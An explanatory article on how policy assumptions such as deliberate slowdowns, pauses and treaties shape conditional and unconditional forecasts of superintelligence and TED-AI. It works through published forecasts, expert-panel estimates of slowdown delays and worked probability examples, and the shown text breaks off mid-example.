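# How policy changes forecasts of superintelligence: conditional and unconditional estimates

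## What is a conditional forecast of superintelligence, and how does it differ from an unconditional one?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers, forecasting groups and AI companies publish estimates of when somebody will build it, usually as a probability for a given year. These estimates depend partly on technical matters, such as how fast computing power grows, and partly on politics, since governments and companies can choose to go slower. A conditional forecast makes an assumption about the politics, for example that nobody slows development down. An unconditional forecast takes everything into account, including the chance of each possible policy. Two published estimates can therefore differ widely even when the forecasters have the same expectations about the technology.

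### Milestones

Forecasters attach their probabilities to several different milestones. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, adopted the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The foundation later found that most newcomers misread this definition, perhaps because it sounds like talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whereas superintelligence, as the Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry notes, is defined by its capabilities. A system could therefore meet one definition without meeting the other. A company might keep a superintelligent system in its own data centre for months before it affected the economy, and a weaker system might transform the world because so many copies of it were running.

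The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the most exact test for superintelligence itself. A system passes if, placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. The quality of its work must also exceed the best human's by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. The group also tracks a milestone just short of this, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The test for TED-AI uses the same 95% of jobs without the extra margin of quality.

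Few definitions are this careful. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call for a ban from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, replaces "essentially all" with "most". A system could easily meet the looser definition years before the stricter one.

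Differences of this size affect the forecast dates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The AI Futures Project gives the survey's medians as 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Both dates now look very late, but the gap is still striking, because a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job.

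Even when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median estimate of how long it will take, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. "Automating AI research" might mean that research would continue slowly if all the humans left, or that it would go faster without them. The blog's author expects roughly three years between the two. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it likely that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their estimates for TED-AI by the same deadline ranged from 35% to 65%.

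Policy is another reason to define milestones precisely. A law that allowed AI as capable as top experts but nothing more capable would barely change a forecast of TED-AI but would greatly change a forecast of superintelligence.

### How the two kinds of forecast fit together

An ordinary, or unconditional, forecasting question is whether the Democrats will win the next election, to use an example from *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). A conditional question is how likely a stock market crash would be if they won. For superintelligence, the condition of most interest is a deliberate slowdown, meaning any intentional delay to the most advanced AI, whether companies volunteer for it or governments mandate it. Many people writing in 2026 call this "pacing".

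Let S stand for the event that somebody builds superintelligence by the end of 2030, and read the vertical bar as "given". The law of total probability, a basic theorem, then connects the two kinds of forecast:

P(S) = P(S | slowdown) × P(slowdown) + P(S | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown)

The left-hand side is the unconditional forecast. On the right are two conditional forecasts, each weighted by the chance that its condition comes true.

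Here is an invented example. Two forecasters agree that S has a 70% chance without a slowdown and a 30% chance with one. The first thinks a slowdown very unlikely, at 5%, and the second gives it 60%. Their unconditional forecasts are:

0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.68

0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.46

One forecaster publishes 68% and the other 46%. They agree about the technology and differ only about politics, though a reader might mistake the second for a sceptic about AI. With these numbers, each additional ten percentage points of probability given to a slowdown lowers the unconditional forecast by four points.

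A reader also cannot work backwards from the total to its parts. A third forecaster might give a slowdown only a 10% chance but expect slower technical progress, and so give S a 48% chance if nobody intervenes and 28% if somebody does. The total is again 46%. The second and third forecasters disagree about nearly every part of the sum, but a reader could see this only if the parts were given separately.

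Some real numbers of this form exist. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop, which Aldred (2023) wrote up in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*. One group of questions concerned language-model agents that improve themselves by improving the software "wrappers" around them. The median participant gave this a 90% chance without a rule restricting models' access to their own programming interfaces (the channels through which other software calls a model), and 67% with such a rule. The chance of the rule by 2027 was 7%. The law of total probability turns these figures into an unconditional forecast of about 88%:

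0.67 × 0.07 + 0.90 × 0.93 ≈ 0.88

The total is therefore very close to the no-policy figure and barely reflects the 23-point difference between the two conditional forecasts. The 88% is only an illustration, since five or six people on average answered each question and medians from separate questions don't strictly combine this way. In general, though, when a policy is improbable, an unconditional forecast gives almost no information about what adopting it would mean.

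Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition isn't met. Alexander notes that prediction markets have to refund the bets in that case. If a slowdown happens, the events of 2030 will neither confirm nor refute the 70% that both forecasters gave for a world without one. An unconditional forecast can always be scored, but a bad score doesn't show whether the forecaster misjudged the technology or the politics.

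There is a complication in the word "slowdown", because it covers policies of very different strength:

- A pause stops the improvement of frontier models for a time; Lifland and colleagues would like the whole industry to take one.
- Limits on compute cap the computing power that developers may use to train, run or experiment on AI models.
- Limits on AI-run research restrict how far AI systems may do the work of improving AI, as in the plan that *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises, which would prohibit rapid "intelligence explosions" driven by automated research.
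- Testing duties oblige developers to examine a model for dangers, or let outsiders do so, before they go further.
- An international agreement commits several countries, above all the United States and China, to some mixture of these measures.

The 30% in the example is therefore an average over kinds of slowdown. Suppose that three quarters of the slowdowns the forecasters have in mind are mere testing duties, under which S has a 38% chance, and a quarter are strict treaties, under which it has 6%. The weighted average is 30%. If treaties became as likely as testing duties, the average would drop to 22% without any news about the technology. Some politics remains inside a conditional forecast unless the condition is quite specific about the policy, its start date and its strength. (Even then, the probability given a policy can differ from the effect of that policy.)

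### Three baselines

"No slowdown" needs the same care, because people use at least three different baselines as if they were one.

The most extreme baseline is no regulation at all, where governments repeal whatever rules they have and companies go as fast as money and technology permit. Another baseline continues today's laws and habits, with existing rules still in force and companies still testing models and holding some of them back. The third assumes no slowdown beyond that of the recent past. Forecasters who extend a trend line adopt this one, often without saying so, because the trend already includes whatever slowing effect rules and caution had in those years.

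The phrase "the current status quo of unregulated development", in the Future of Life Institute's press release, is a small example of the confusion because it equates today's arrangements with having no rules at all.

Continuing today's laws is different from continuing today's amount of drag, because the same law can slow development more as research speeds up. Suppose a law requires one month of testing before work on the next generation of models can begin. While a generation takes twelve months of work, the law makes each cycle about 8% longer. If AI-run research later cuts the work to one month, the same law doubles the length of the cycle. The slowdown is then substantial compared with the recent past, even though no new law has passed. Whether this counts as "no slowdown" depends on which baseline the forecaster meant. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown,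 which is closest to the third baseline but leaves a case like this one open to argument.

Energy analysts have dealt with this sort of problem for decades. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes an annual World Energy Outlook with several scenarios, each based on different policy assumptions. *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (IEA, 2025) explains the two that start from present conditions. The Current Policies Scenario includes only laws and measures already in place. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have proposed but not yet adopted, though it doesn't assume that all of them will be carried out. The IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario in 2020 and brought it back in 2025, and both scenarios appear again in the 2026 edition, as Evans (2026) reports in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*.

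In both scenarios, new cars in Japan use about 4 litres per 100 kilometres in 2030. Efficiency then stays at that level in the Current Policies Scenario, while in the Stated Policies Scenario standards keep tightening in line with past ambition and reach about 3 litres in 2050. Similarly, a forecaster who assumes that today's AI policy continues must choose between freezing the rules of 2026 and assuming that governments will keep making rules at their recent pace.

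The resulting projections differ by a lot. In the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, a summary of the 2025 outlook, world oil demand grows to 113 million barrels a day in 2050 under current policies. Under stated policies, it levels off at 102 million around 2030 and then slowly declines. It would be wrong to quote either figure as "the IEA's forecast", because each depends on a policy assumption and the agency says that none of its scenarios is a forecast. The IEA gives conditional projections but not the probability of each scenario, which the law of total probability requires to produce an unconditional forecast.

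Policy doesn't explain the whole gap between the two oil figures, because the IEA also assumes slower progress on technological barriers in the Current Policies Scenario. The agency warns against the label "business as usual" because, where new technologies are already spreading fast, business as usual would mean continued and sometimes accelerating change. That warning seems to apply at least as strongly to AI.

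Energy forecasting has a practice that looks well worth copying in forecasts of superintelligence. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), which compares outlooks from many organisations, groups them by policy assumption, so that readers don't treat a reference case and an ambitious climate scenario as answers to the same question. The outlooks still disagree widely, with projected growth in natural gas use by 2050 ranging from 7–8% to 56% across the reference and evolving-policies cases, but readers can see which disagreements are about policy.

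The IEA also publishes a net-zero scenario, which works backwards from a climate target to the steps that would meet it. The closest parallel in AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that the group presents as a recommendation and explicitly not as a prediction.

### By a given date, or ever

In *AI 2040*, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. How much this changes a forecast depends on the forecast's deadline. If the plan works as written, the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 falls to almost nothing, but the chance by 2060 may hardly change, and the chance that somebody eventually builds it may not change at all. The researchers intend only a delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they believe people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to be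 ready.

Suppose both of the invented forecasters think there is a 90% chance that somebody eventually builds superintelligence, with or without a slowdown this decade. The weighted sum is then 90%, whatever probability each gives the slowdown. Their disagreement about politics separates their forecasts for 2030 by 22 points, but it doesn't change their forecasts of whether superintelligence is ever built.

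A forecast can be drawn as a curve of the probability that superintelligence has arrived by each year, rising towards some ceiling. A temporary slowdown shifts part of the curve to the right, while a permanent and effective ban would lower the ceiling. Readers can't tell the two apart from a forecast for 2030 alone. Some proposals could also turn out to be either. The Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" certain conditions hold, including a broad scientific consensus on safety, and sets no end date. Such a ban might last five years or forever, depending on whether and when the conditions are met.

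Delay alone can also slightly lower the probability that superintelligence is ever built, because a war, an economic collapse or a change of mind might end the effort during any of the added years.

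## What do well-known forecasts assume about policy?

Most of the forecasts of very short timelines that circulated in late 2026 assume that nobody slows AI development. Prediction markets and expert panels usually account for the chance that somebody will. Older surveys of AI researchers are harder to classify because their wording leaves unclear whether respondents should consider that possibility. Many of these forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a roughly human-level milestone that nearly every forecaster defines differently.

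### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

In the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace a company's human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They don't repeat the condition for this second forecast, but presumably mean it to apply to both.

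The update followed a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated several trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. The trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gave July or September 2027. The trend in how much Anthropic automates its research tasks gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. These trends measure technical progress and can't show whether governments and companies will let it continue, so the forecast accounts for politics only through the assumption.

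The group's assumption was stronger in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called the group's forecasts "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible" and presented this as a clarification of what they were forecasting. Taken literally, that is the most extreme of the three baselines. *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, by a blogger who writes as Oscar, adds a Swift Centre panel's forecast of slowdowns to the group's dates. It interprets the milder November wording as meaning no more pacing than in the recent past.

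The change of wording can't explain why the group's dates moved earlier, because the milder assumption allows slightly more delay and would, on its own, have moved the dates later.

The August forecasts also show how much uncertainty remains when policy is excluded. They predict when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. The dates by which they were 90% confident it would exist ranged much more widely, from April 2030 for Kokotajlo to January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. None of that spread comes from regulation, because all three assumed full-speed development. A forecast with a long tail therefore doesn't necessarily account for policy.

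In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, "without any slowdown interventions". Jurkovic spends much of the post arguing for such interventions, and urges people without technical skills to press AI companies or the government of California for a pause, or for aggressive pacing, within six to twelve months. Lifland and colleagues also use their forecast to call for a pause. Both forecasts describe a future that the forecasters hope to prevent, and the condition behind them will be false if the forecasters' advice succeeds.

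In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A footnote makes these estimates conditional on no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and "no international pause on AI research". It doesn't exclude national laws or voluntary slowdowns by companies, so the estimates are unconditional with respect to those.

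Regulation matters more in Alexander's account of what happens after AGI. The "diffusion gap" is the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. Alexander gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. Regulation accounts for much of the probability of a gap longer than three years and almost all of the probability of one longer than ten.

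However, that long tail concerns the use of AI, and Alexander treats the arrival of superhuman AI separately. The median gap between AGI and AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields is four years. Alexander's reasons for a longer gap are technical, such as compute shortages and a lack of training data. This seems sensible, since a rule that keeps AI out of hospitals or law firms doesn't stop a company from training its next model. So ordinary regulation could delay transformative AI by a decade and barely affect the date of superintelligence.

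### Forecasts that include policy

Through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, about the future of AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth survey wave, from April and May 2026. The panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. The median expert put this at 80%, with a median year of 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

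The question as published contains no policy condition, so the panellists should have allowed for bans, treaties and everything else. Policy can also affect when the milestone is reached because of how AGI is defined. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A government that let companies build such a system but not sell it would delay the milestone even though the technology existed.

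The year 2050 does depend on one condition, namely that the panel agrees AGI exists at some point before 2100. The experts' overall probability for 2050 is therefore lower than 50%:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. The experts' conditional figures are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall probability reaches 50% roughly in the late 2050s, though this estimate combines medians from separate questions. Even before any adjustment for policy, 2050 is several years too early as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

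Policy also doesn't explain the whole difference between the panel's dates and those of the AI Futures Project. The milestones differ, and the panel answered half a year before METR's report. The panellists may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less. No major slowdown took place in those months, so an allowance for policy can't excuse the error.

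Forecasts from prediction markets and platforms such as Metaculus include the effects of policy by default. An ordinary question about when AGI will arrive depends only on whether the milestone occurs, so a treaty that prevents AGI counts the same as a technical failure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), found that markets' central estimates in early 2026 were in the 2030s. Metaculus estimates of the time until AGI had fallen from about 50 years to about five years as of 2025.

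In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance that transformative AGI, meaning AI able to do nearly any human task cheaply, would arrive by 2043. They multiplied ten probabilities, five for technical and industrial steps and five for avoiding derailment by regulation, AI-caused delays, wars, pandemics and economic depressions. They gave a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by regulation.

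Removing the regulation factor (dividing by 0.70) raises the estimate only to about 0.6%. Nearly all the pessimism came from the technical steps, and recent progress has made it look badly mistaken. The format is still useful because readers who disagree about regulation can substitute their own figure. However, each factor assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, so the 70% is the chance of avoiding derailment in a world where AGI is technically within reach. Governments may well be more eager to regulate in that world than they are today.

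### Researcher surveys and *AI 2027*

The surveys of AI researchers come closer to forecasting the technology alone, but they don't fully exclude policy. For the question behind the 2047 median, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". It's unclear whether a ban on advanced AI would count as such a disruption, since it would stop one line of research but leave physics and medicine largely as they were. A respondent who expected a ban could reasonably have included it or ignored it. Grace and colleagues also told respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anybody adopts it, so restrictions on the use of AI shouldn't have affected the answers.

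The question about automating all occupations, which had a median of 2116, didn't include the clause about disruption. Grace and colleagues mention this as one possible cause of the 69-year gap between the two medians. Another is that respondents to the occupations question first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The survey doesn't show how much the clause contributed, but it probably explains only a small part of the gap. Other details of wording had large effects. The median estimate for the 2047 milestone was 34 years away among people who gave a probability for fixed years, and 17 years away among people who gave a year for fixed probabilities.

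*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) provides a rough comparison from an earlier survey. The 2019 survey included a new sample of researchers and a group recontacted from a 2016 survey. Only the recontacted group was told to assume no major disruption of science. One would expect that instruction to produce earlier dates, yet this group's median was 2076 and the new sample's was 2060. However, the recontacted group had only 49 members and was asked about a harder milestone, machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. The new sample's milestone covered a little over 90% of economically relevant tasks. These differences seem to have hidden any effect of the instruction.

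No newer edition had replaced the 2023 survey by early 2026, when Sarma and colleagues still described it as the most recent large one. Katja Grace had written in July 2025 that results from 2024 "should be out soon", in reply to a question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* The 2047 date therefore reflects what researchers believed in 2023.

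In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed story with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They intended it as an accurate prediction rather than a recommendation. They finished the race ending first, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Somebody builds superintelligence in both endings, so the slowdown mainly affects how safely that happens. An unconditional forecast would need a probability for each ending and for all the futures that resemble neither.

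The year in the title also misled readers. In November 2025 the group added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI and that its medians were somewhat later. A long tail of late dates can make the median later than the most likely year.

| Forecast | Date | Milestone | Number | Policy assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher; TED-AI | Likely in 2027; 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
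| Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Jurkovic | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 | No slowdown interventions |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 | No international pause; other policies included |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so | None stated, so policy is included |
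| Prediction markets, according to Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AGI, variously defined | Central estimates in the 2030s | Policy included by default |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year | One ending with a slowdown, one without |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption of science; AI policy unclear |
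| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | All occupations automatable | 50% by 2116 | None stated |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | Transformative AGI | 0.4% by 2043 | Included, as a separate factor of 70% |
| Zhang and colleagues, new sample | 2019 | Machines better at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 50% by 2060 | None stated |

### What goes wrong when readers mix them

The most common mistake is to read a no-slowdown forecast as an unconditional prediction. *Reflections on AI Timelines* (2026), a blog post, describes Kokotajlo's April 2026 forecast as a belief that there is a one-in-four chance of AGI by the end of 2027. The blogger is hardly to blame, since the AI Futures Project published its clarification only in August. News coverage simplifies forecasts further. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reports in its headline that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon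 as next year", and neither the headline nor the summary line mentions policy.

For near dates the mistake may not matter much. If the 25% assumes no slowdown, and a slowdown has a 20% chance and would cut the probability of AGI to 5%, the unconditional figure is 21%. For later dates the difference can be much larger, because governments have more time to act. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before humans lose the ability to stop AI. Some of those pauses might come after AGI, so the 40% can't be applied directly to the forecast for 2034. But that forecast still depends on a condition that Alexander thinks could easily fail, so it isn't Alexander's full expectation.

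Forecasters also drop the no-slowdown condition. After giving the no-slowdown median, Jurkovic writes that METR's report is evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away, even allowing for several kinds of uncertainty. The uncertainties named are about technology and evidence. Jurkovic's older post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, originally gave an unconditional median of three years for AGI. A note from November 2026 gives a median around the end of 2027, "assuming no deliberate slowdown", and calls this a return to roughly the original timeline. The two medians are comparable only if Jurkovic was already assuming no slowdown in the original forecast without saying so.

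Unclear conditions can also make forecasts appear to disagree when they don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disputes the AI Futures Project's forecast and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If that figure accounted for policy, the two sides might agree entirely. A 52% chance without a slowdown, combined with a 10% chance of a slowdown that rules out 2027, comes to about 47%. Mowshowitz doesn't state this condition but probably means a no-slowdown forecast, since he later writes that pacing would make the timelines longer.

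The opposite mistake is to cite a market as evidence about technology alone. Imagine a market that gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035. It would be natural to conclude that AI has a 40% chance of falling short technically. But if traders see a 25% chance of a ban that would certainly prevent AGI by then, their probability without a ban is 80%:

0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

The chance of falling short without a ban is 20%, half the 40% that the market price suggests. If the market later drops to 50%, progress may have disappointed, or the chance of a ban may have risen to 37.5%. The drop could even happen because a leap in AI's abilities frightened governments into action, so it would be a mistake to assume that a lower price means AI is stalling.

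A third problem is how to score these forecasts. If a serious slowdown begins in early 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears that year, critics will probably say that Lifland and colleagues were wrong, although a forecast is untested if its condition fails. "Substantial" also has no agreed threshold, so forecasters whose dates had passed could point to a month or two of voluntary caution and claim that the condition hadn't held.

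One remedy is to score the pace of progress as well as the final date. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this for *AI 2027* in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In February 2026 they found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By November, the group read METR's estimate as putting the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. A slowdown in 2027 wouldn't invalidate such results, but it would prevent anyone from checking what would have happened without it.

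### Whether to publish no-slowdown forecasts

The best argument for no-slowdown forecasts is that policy is partly the reader's choice. Suppose a government asks how likely superintelligence is by 2030 so it can decide whether to sign a treaty. If the forecasters expect it to sign, and expect the treaty to work, their unconditional probability will be low. The government might then conclude that it doesn't need a treaty, even though the low probability depends on its signing one. A no-slowdown forecast avoids this circularity.

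Expertise is another reason to leave politics out. People who understand trends in AI research may know little about Congress or the Chinese leadership, and their guesses about politics could make a good technical forecast worse. Other people can add politics later, as Oscar did. Sarma and colleagues also favour conditional forecasts, because decision-makers who know only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell much about whether their actions would change it. But they want forecasters to show how timelines differ under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, which requires at least one forecast with a slowdown to compare with the no-slowdown one.

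The main argument against conditional forecasts is that readers drop the condition, and the examples from November 2026 suggest that this happens quickly, sometimes within the same post. Many readers, such as a student deciding what to study or a charity planning its next ten years, also can't control what governments and companies do, so they need the unconditional probability. Mowshowitz advises people to prepare both for superintelligence in 2027 and for a longer wait. To divide their effort sensibly, they need some idea of how likely a slowdown is.

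These objections to publishing a no-slowdown forecast are much weaker if an unconditional forecast appears beside it. Forecasters who don't feel able to judge the politics can at least say so, define "substantial slowdown", and state the condition wherever they give the number, including in the headline and on the chart.

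## How likely is a deliberate slowdown, and how far does it move the forecast?

In December 2026 a panel of forecasters gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing would delay TED-AI by a year or more. Macroscopic Ventures, a grant-maker and investor, commissioned the panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. Oscar published the results and added the panel's delays to the AI Futures Project's no-slowdown forecast, which made the median date for TED-AI 7 to 9 months later. The same shift would move a median of the end of 2027 to roughly the third quarter of 2028.

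### What the panel forecast

The forecasters gave probabilities for delays of at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months, both for slowdowns that the US government mandates and for deliberate slowdowns of any kind, including voluntary ones. The 19% is for slowdowns of any kind. Oscar puts the median delay in the panel's pooled forecast at about four months and the mean at about eight. The panel thought a delay of at least a year fairly unlikely.

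The forecasters thought a one-month delay would be easy to cause. Some thought the companies' existing safety measures might already have caused one. It's unclear how long those measures have delayed TED-AI, and it may stay unclear, because nobody will observe when TED-AI would have arrived without them. The panel's answers will be hard to score for the same reason.

Longer delays require more cooperation. One or two companies can slow down voluntarily, but the forecasters noted that coordinating all the companies near the frontier would be harder. That may take a government, and governments are more likely to act after a warning shot, an AI-caused incident serious enough to change what they are willing to do. Within the United States, the forecasters expected state governments to be more likely than the federal government to attempt a slowdown but less able to cause a long one. A federal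 law needs the support of either the president or two-thirds of both chambers of Congress.

The forecasters disagreed most clearly about mandated slowdowns. Four of them put the chance of at least a month's delay at 25–30% and four put it at 55–70%, which suggests a panel of eight with no estimates between 30% and 55%. The midpoints of the two ranges average 45%, but none of the forecasters gave that probability, so it makes more sense to treat the average as uncertainty about which group is right.

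The lower camp tended to have the shortest timelines. If TED-AI is a year away, Congress would have to pass a law, and an agency would have to enforce it, within a few months. Someone who expects TED-AI in 2032 can imagine several sessions of Congress and at least one presidential election before then. So the two camps may disagree more about how much time politicians have than about the politicians themselves.

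The forecasters also disagreed about how long a serious slowdown would last. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years ranged from 17% to 80%. Combined with the pooled 19% chance of a one-year delay, these estimates imply a 3% to 15% chance of a two-year delay. Much of the variation came from different views about how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed alone, and how likely the two countries were to reach a deal. A high estimate may be reasonable, because a government that has held back its own companies for a year has perhaps already dealt with the problem of foreign competition and can continue for another year.

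Oscar recommends treating the panel as an important input without deferring to it fully. The forecasters are generalists, who usually do well on near-term questions, but Oscar suspects they may have underrated one route to a long delay. A short pause could give the public and governments time to take the matter seriously, and governments might then legislate a longer one.

### Adding a delay to an arrival date

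The AI Futures Project's forecast gives a probability for each possible arrival date if there is no slowdown. For each of the group's forecasters, Oscar took the dates that the group's model produced in August 2026 and shifted them to match that forecaster's median and end-2027 probability from November. Oscar then drew a delay at random from the panel's pooled forecast for slowdowns of any kind, filling in the values between the panel's four thresholds, and added the delay to an arrival date. Repeating this many times gave a new forecast.

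This is the law of total probability again, with a whole range of delays in place of a single slowdown. For any date *t*, one adds up the following over all possible delays *d*:

P(delay = *d*) × P(TED-AI by *t* − *d* without a slowdown)

The median date moves by about eight months, which is close to the mean delay and about twice the median delay. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 40% chance of a one-month delay and a 20% chance each of delays of 4, 10 and 24 months. The median delay is then four months and the mean is eight, as in the panel's forecast.

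If TED-AI were certain to arrive in exactly 24 months without a delay, the median date would move by four months. The median would be the same whether the longest delay lasted 24 months or 24 years, because it depends only on how many outcomes fall on each side of it.

Now suppose that nobody knows the date, and that TED-AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 48 months. Without a slowdown the median is still month 24. With the delays it is month 32, since the chance of arrival by then is exactly one half:

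0.40 × 31/48 + 0.20 × 28/48 + 0.20 × 22/48 + 0.20 × 8/48 = 0.50

Each fraction is the chance that TED-AI arrives by month 32 despite the delay. With a 24-month delay, for instance, that happens only if TED-AI would have arrived by month 8 without the delay. Each additional month of delay reduces the fraction by 1/48, so a delay lowers the chance in proportion to its length. The median date therefore moves by the mean delay, eight months.

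The AI Futures Project's forecasts are much closer to this case than to the one with a known date, because they spread the probability of TED-AI's arrival over many years. But they aren't perfectly flat, and each forecaster's curve has a different shape, which is presumably why the shift ranges from 7 to 9 months.

The rule fails for extremely long delays. If the example had a one-in-five chance of a permanent ban instead of a 24-month delay, the mean delay would be infinite and the chance that anybody ever builds TED-AI would fall to 80%, but the median date would move only from month 32 to month 34. The panel's questions covered delays of only up to 24 months, so its forecast provides little evidence about a permanent ban.

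A shift of 7 to 9 months sounds modest, but it can change the probability for a particular date considerably. Oscar gives the example of somebody whose chance of no TED-AI by the end of 2028 rises from about 20% without a slowdown to about 40% with the panel's delays included. The invented delays produce a similar result. Suppose that, without a slowdown, TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving during 2027 and a 30% chance of arriving during 2028, spread evenly over each year:

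| Delay | Chance of this delay | Chance of TED-AI by the end of 2028 with this delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40% | 77.5% |
| 4 months | 20% | 70% |
| 10 months | 20% | 55% |
| 24 months | 20% | 0% |

The weighted average of the last column is 56%, so the chance of no TED-AI by the end of 2028 rises from 20% to 44%. The 24-month delay accounts for 16 of those 24 percentage points. The change is much smaller for a reader who doubts that a slowdown could last two years, and the panel was deeply divided about two-year delays.

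Accounting for possible slowdowns lowers the chance that TED-AI arrives by the end of 2028 from 80% to 60%, and so doubles the chance that it hasn't, from 20% to 40%. Oscar infers that work useful on medium timelines may be about twice as valuable as it would seem without slowdowns. For example, a safety project that will produce results only in 2029 is useful mainly if TED-AI hasn't arrived by then. Oscar still treats very short timelines as a pressing concern, because the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 has fallen by only a quarter.

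The panel may also have counted some of the delay twice. Oscar reads the November dates as already including any delay from the companies' existing caution, but some panellists counted that caution towards the first month of delay. Correcting for this would probably shorten the shift by a few weeks at most.

### If slowdowns depend on timelines

The larger assumption in the calculation is that a slowdown is equally likely whether TED-AI would otherwise come soon or late. Oscar states this assumption but doubts it. Longer timelines give governments more time to understand the situation and pass strong laws, but very fast progress is frightening and may make people more eager to slow it down. Oscar expects the extra time to matter more.

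An invented example shows what is at stake. Without a slowdown, TED-AI would arrive either in mid-2027 or in mid-2030, with equal probability. A slowdown would last two years, and its overall chance is 30%. That chance can be the same on both timelines, or it can be concentrated on one of them:

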